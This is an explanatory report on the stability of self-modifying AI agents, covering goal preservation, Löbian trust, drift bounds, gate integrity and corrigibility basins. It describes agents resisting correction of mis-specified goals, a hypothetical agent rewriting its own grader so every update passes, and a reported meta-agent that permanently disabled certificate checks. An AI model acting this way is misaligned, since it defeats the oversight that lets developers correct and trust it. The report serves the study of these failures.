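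In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. Such a system judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. It rejects a change to those goals because its future self would pursue the new ones instead, and its present goals would probably go unmet.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action and also the policy it will follow at the next step. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ per step. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

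| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its actions? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Not necessarily | Adopts goals that are trivially satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Resists correction |

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement and then has no incentive to win at chess. A realistic agent keeps its original utility function because its future self would lose games after the replacement.

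For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where h is the history so far, π₁ is the original policy, πₜ is the policy in use at time t, and Q₁ is expected future utility by the original utility function. However often the agent has rewritten itself, it still acts as well by its original goals as the original policy would.

The theorem requires the agent to be a perfect optimizer at the start and to know which of its actions will modify it. Neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function may depend on the modifications. The result also holds only for histories the agent's own actions produce. A later version could behave terribly in situations it would never bring about, and its disposition includes how it would behave in those situations too.

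The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary training. Everitt and colleagues treat a standard learning algorithm as one fixed policy that responds to its history, and they leave out changes that someone else makes to the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer fine-tuning a model, even if the model would prefer to stay as it is.

The proof does not require the original goals to be good. If the designers specified the utility function incorrectly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it, which is value lock-in in a single agent. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent designed to learn its values over time may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the change by its current utility function.

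### What small mistakes do

No real agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose initial choice comes within ε of the best achievable value. They found that after t steps of self-modification, the expected loss of future value can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

where 1/(1−γ) is the most value any agent can obtain. The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at time t looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1)δ from the start, so an agent with a tolerance of ε may accept any later loss up to ε/γ^(t−1).

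With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the maximum value is 10 and the worst case grows as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 1.75 |
| 67 onwards | 10 |

By step 67, the agent may be worth nothing by its original standard. With γ = 0.99, this takes 918 steps. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound, but don't claim that typical agents do.

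The theorem assumes only that the agent starts within ε of the best value. If the agent stayed within ε in every later situation, it would by definition never lose more than ε. Staying that close under self-modification is itself a forward invariance property, and the theorem shows that it is not guaranteed.

Mistakes about goals and facts don't grow this way. If a perfect optimizer's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent doesn't repair the mistake, but Tětek and colleagues prove that it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) however long it runs. In the example, that bound is 0.2.

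### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs an ordinary program alongside a proof searcher. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its utility function and its own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, since a better rewrite might turn up later.

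The machine misses every useful change for which it can't find a proof, and its proofs are reliable only if its axioms are correct. For a language model, the axioms would have to imply how a change to billions of weights affects behaviour, and nobody knows how to write them.

Even with perfect axioms, a difficulty remains because the new program will also rewrite itself, using proofs that the old program has never checked. To show that a switch is beneficial, the old program has to establish in advance that those proofs will be trustworthy.

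### The Löbian obstacle

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studied this problem for years under the name "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes it as the task of ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its own future versions. If a future version is more capable, the present one can't predict its actions and check them one by one, so it has to trust the future version on general grounds.

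Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such trust in 2013, in work on "tiling agents", which approve successors like themselves just as one tile follows another across a floor. Suppose agent A acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is acceptable. It considers building agent B, which will follow the same rule with the same T. A would like to reason as follows:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is acceptable.
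2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that B takes will be acceptable.

The second step fails. To use it for a sentence P, T has to prove □P → P, where □P means "T proves P". By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P. So if T could prove □P → P for every sentence P, it would prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose that T proves □P → P.

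1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence S that T can prove equivalent to □S → P.
2. So if T proves S, it also proves □S → P. It can check its own proof of S as well, so it proves □S. Together these give P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with the supposition □P → P gives □S → P.
4. That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
5. T can check this proof too, so it proves □S, and step 3 then gives P.

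For the two agents, this means A can trust B's proof about a particular action only if T already proves, without reference to B, that the action is acceptable. A would have to find those proofs itself for actions it can't predict.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) presents a toy version of the problem. A program that accepts any provably safe successor cannot prove that it is safe itself, but a small change to the program lets it trust itself.

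### Partial remedies

One remedy gives each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But the hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this limit, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

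An agent can also trust its future versions too much. Suppose it must press a button at some point and can prove that tomorrow's version will press it. It then has no need to press the button today, but tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses it. This "procrastination paradox" threatens liveness goals, which require something good to happen eventually. It is less of a threat to forward invariance, because a system that leaves the region must do so at a specific step, which the version responsible had to approve.

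Another remedy is to use probabilistic reasoning instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For every self-modifying policy, there is then an equally valuable one that behaves identically without modifying itself, so the agent never strictly prefers to self-modify. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, and no version of it has to trust another.

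If the agent instead chooses one action at a time, it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red, even though pressing green both times would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. The theorem for this case assumes that such situations don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

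They also sketch a version in which the agent must correctly foresee its own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this to allow an error of ε, and finds that the agent's preference for any self-modification is then at most ε. If ε stayed fixed, the agent could still prefer a small self-modification at every step, so ε has to shrink to zero as the agent learns. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for researchers to join this work, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

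A third remedy is to keep the proof checker fixed. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification, so that people can prove properties of the whole system. If every accepted change comes with a proof in T that the new state is acceptable, people who trust T can conclude that the state always stays acceptable. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system never has to prove that T is trustworthy. The approach works for properties that someone can define in code, but no one can yet define an acceptable disposition that way.

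### How much may the agent become able to express?

Self-modification can also destroy the statistical basis for trusting a model. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* when an agent that redesigns its own learning process can still learn from data.

Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Suppose a classifier labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree 3, it can give any four points any labels, and in general the VC dimension is the degree plus one. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so an agent rewarded for fit may keep raising it. At degree 999, the classifier can fit 1,000 random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit no longer shows that it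 has learned anything.

Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible for every data distribution if and only if the set of all reachable models has a bounded VC dimension. Bounding the VC dimension of each model family separately isn't enough. A family with one model has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that moves through enough such families could reach a model for every possible labelling.

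Their "Two-Gate" rule accepts a modification only if the new family lies inside a larger family fixed in advance, with capacity at most K, and only if the new model's validation error is lower by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here τ is the required improvement, and ε_V is roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for n validation examples and a chance of error δ. Ignoring constants, K = 100, δ = 1% and n = 10,000 give ε_V ≈ 0.10. A modification would then have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. If K were about 8 billion, comparable to the number of weights in a small chat model, reducing ε_V to 0.01 would take some 80 trillion examples.

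Each accepted modification also lowers the true error by at least τ, so the rule can accept only a finite number of them. With an initial error of 5% and τ = 0.1 percentage points, it can accept at most 50.

The theorem is about accuracy, and a family with small capacity can still contain models with terrible values. A gate that tests each frozen candidate on fresh cases, like the gates with an error budget, doesn't need a capacity bound. The bound is useful mainly because it lets the agent reuse the same validation data.

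### Measured drift in SAHOO

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure goal drift during repeated self-improvement. They gave Qwen3-8B 63 programming problems, 63 maths problems and 63 questions that test truthfulness. Their software scored each answer and prompted the model for a better one, for up to 20 cycles.

They compared each answer with the first one using a Goal Drift Index:

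GDI = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

The process was to stop if the index rose above 0.44, so in this report's notation h = 0.44 − GDI.

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Mean GDI | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
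| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. A violation stopped the process only if the answer satisfied none of its constraints.

The experiment is weak evidence about self-modifying agents. Sahoo and colleagues refer to an improved model after each cycle, but they describe changing only the prompt, which is closer to revising a draft than to changing the agent. The index also compares texts, not goals. Replacing a wrong solution with a correct one can raise it a lot, while adding "not" to a true statement may barely change it.

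They ran no comparison without the safeguards and only suggest that drift would probably have been worse. The averages also hide the cases that matter for invariance. The overall mean was 0.335 with a standard deviation of 0.120, so if the values roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth would be above 0.44.

The paper contradicts itself on basic facts, too. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18. (The count of 173 converged tasks out of 189 matches 91.5%.)

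### When the agent can change its evaluator

Any gate or stopping rule can fail if the agent can rewrite it. Suppose the gate accepts an update when a grader measures a failure rate of at most 5%, and the grader is part of the agent's code. One accepted update could replace the grader with one that never reports a failure, and every later model would then pass.

In control terms, the grader is now part of the state. The set of states in which the grader accepts the model may well be forward invariant, but it now includes the worst possible models paired with a grader that accepts everything. The chess agent that sets its utility to 1 likewise meets its criterion by changing it.

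An agent can also weaken its safeguards without intending to cheat. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" rewrites both a working agent and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta-agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

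Pu and colleagues also warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures. A change to the improvement mechanism can therefore invalidate earlier checks, even if the model that passed them has not changed.

Wang and colleagues call the missing condition "gate integrity". Developers could make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside the agent, or require every change to the gate to pass a further gate. But the further gate also needs protection, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress. Löb's theorem is another obstacle if the gate relies on proofs and has to approve a replacement that uses the same proof system. An unchangeable gate avoids both problems, but any mistakes in its definition of acceptable behaviour become permanent.

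People could serve as the outside gate. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that human approval would mean much once AI systems design their successors. He asks whether a judge who sees an opaque system label a defendant "high-risk" will ever go against it. It would be harder still to dispute a superhuman AI's argument that an even more capable AI is safe.

A popular proposal is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Conitzer replies that if people hand over all of it, building the AI researcher is their last piece of alignment work, and the combined system they start is either aligned or not. No outside input can then correct the trajectory, so the initial state and the system's own dynamics determine the outcome. Conitzer allows one exception, an AI system that simulates human beings faithfully enough to keep receiving their judgement, but nobody can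 build one at present.

### Could a nearly aligned agent correct itself?

An invariance proof is useful only if the agent starts inside the region. Some researchers hope for attraction instead, where an agent that starts slightly outside the region, or is pushed out by a mistake, returns by itself.

Goal preservation doesn't provide attraction. In the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, an agent keeps whatever utility function it starts with, so if its goals are slightly wrong, they stay that way. Attraction requires an agent that thinks its present goals may be mistaken and wants someone to correct them.

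Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for attraction in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent helps people notice its mistakes, correct them and stay in control. People would generally prefer a more corrigible agent, so an agent that is corrigible enough will help them make it more corrigible. Christiano concludes that a broad basin of attraction surrounds acceptable outcomes. On this view, developers need to land somewhere in the basin but don't have to specify good values exactly.

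Roger Dearnaley argued along similar lines in 2024, in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. He expects a capable agent that is already close to aligned to work out that it should learn what people value, and then to correct its remaining errors. For this kind of self-correction to succeed, three things have to hold:

- The agent cares enough about being aligned to want its errors fixed.
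- It knows enough to find the errors and to make changes that reduce them.
- Its changes never cost it that motivation or that knowledge.

The requirement that the agent keep its motivation and knowledge is forward invariance. It assumes that an agent in the basin stays there, so appealing to a basin can't replace a proof of invariance.

A small example shows how much depends on this. Let x be an agent's distance from full alignment, and suppose that flawed agents make flawed corrections, so that

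x(next) = 2x²

An agent that starts at a distance of 0.4 moves to 0.32, then 0.20, then 0.08, and approaches full alignment. One that starts at 0.6 moves away, to 0.72 and then 1.04. The basin is all distances below 0.5.

If each round of self-modification also adds an error of 0.1, the basin shrinks to distances below 0.36, and the agent that started at 0.4 escapes. Agents inside the smaller basin now settle at a distance of about 0.14 instead of reaching full alignment. If the error exceeds 0.125, the basin disappears. Nobody has measured the corresponding numbers for a real agent.

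Critics doubt that such a basin exists or that developers could reliably reach it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because an agent that has been shut down can't achieve most goals. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues supports his argument to the extent that real agents resemble realistic utility maximizers. Christiano's argument requires a different kind of agent, and Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) questions whether training would reliably produce one.

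Experiments have shown that fine-tuning can undo changes in a language model's behavior. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, and Liu and colleagues removed an acquired political preference with an even mix of answers. But in both cases researchers, not the models, chose the data and applied the correction.

Ben Goertzel proposed a more mathematical approach in 2024. He gives a self-modifying system "metagoals", which are goals about how its goals may change, and bases them on fixed-point theorems. One of these, the contraction mapping theorem, applies when a rule sends a closed set of states into itself and multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor q below 1. The set then contains exactly one state that the rule leaves unchanged, called the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly from any state in the set leads to it. If each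 modification deviates from the rule by at most e, the system still ends up within e/(1−q) of the fixed point, which is 0.05 for q = 0.8 and e = 0.01.

The phrase "into itself" again means forward invariance, this time assumed as a premise. Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under weaker conditions but doesn't guarantee that the system approaches it. The steadily rotating disc, for example, has a fixed point, but its other points never get closer to it.

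Neither theorem guarantees that the fixed point is a good one. In the disc example, gradient flow with c at distance 2 is a contraction on the whole plane, but every model converges to a point outside the acceptable region. Goertzel's other group of metagoals limits how fast goals change. This gives people more time to notice a problem, but small changes can still add up.
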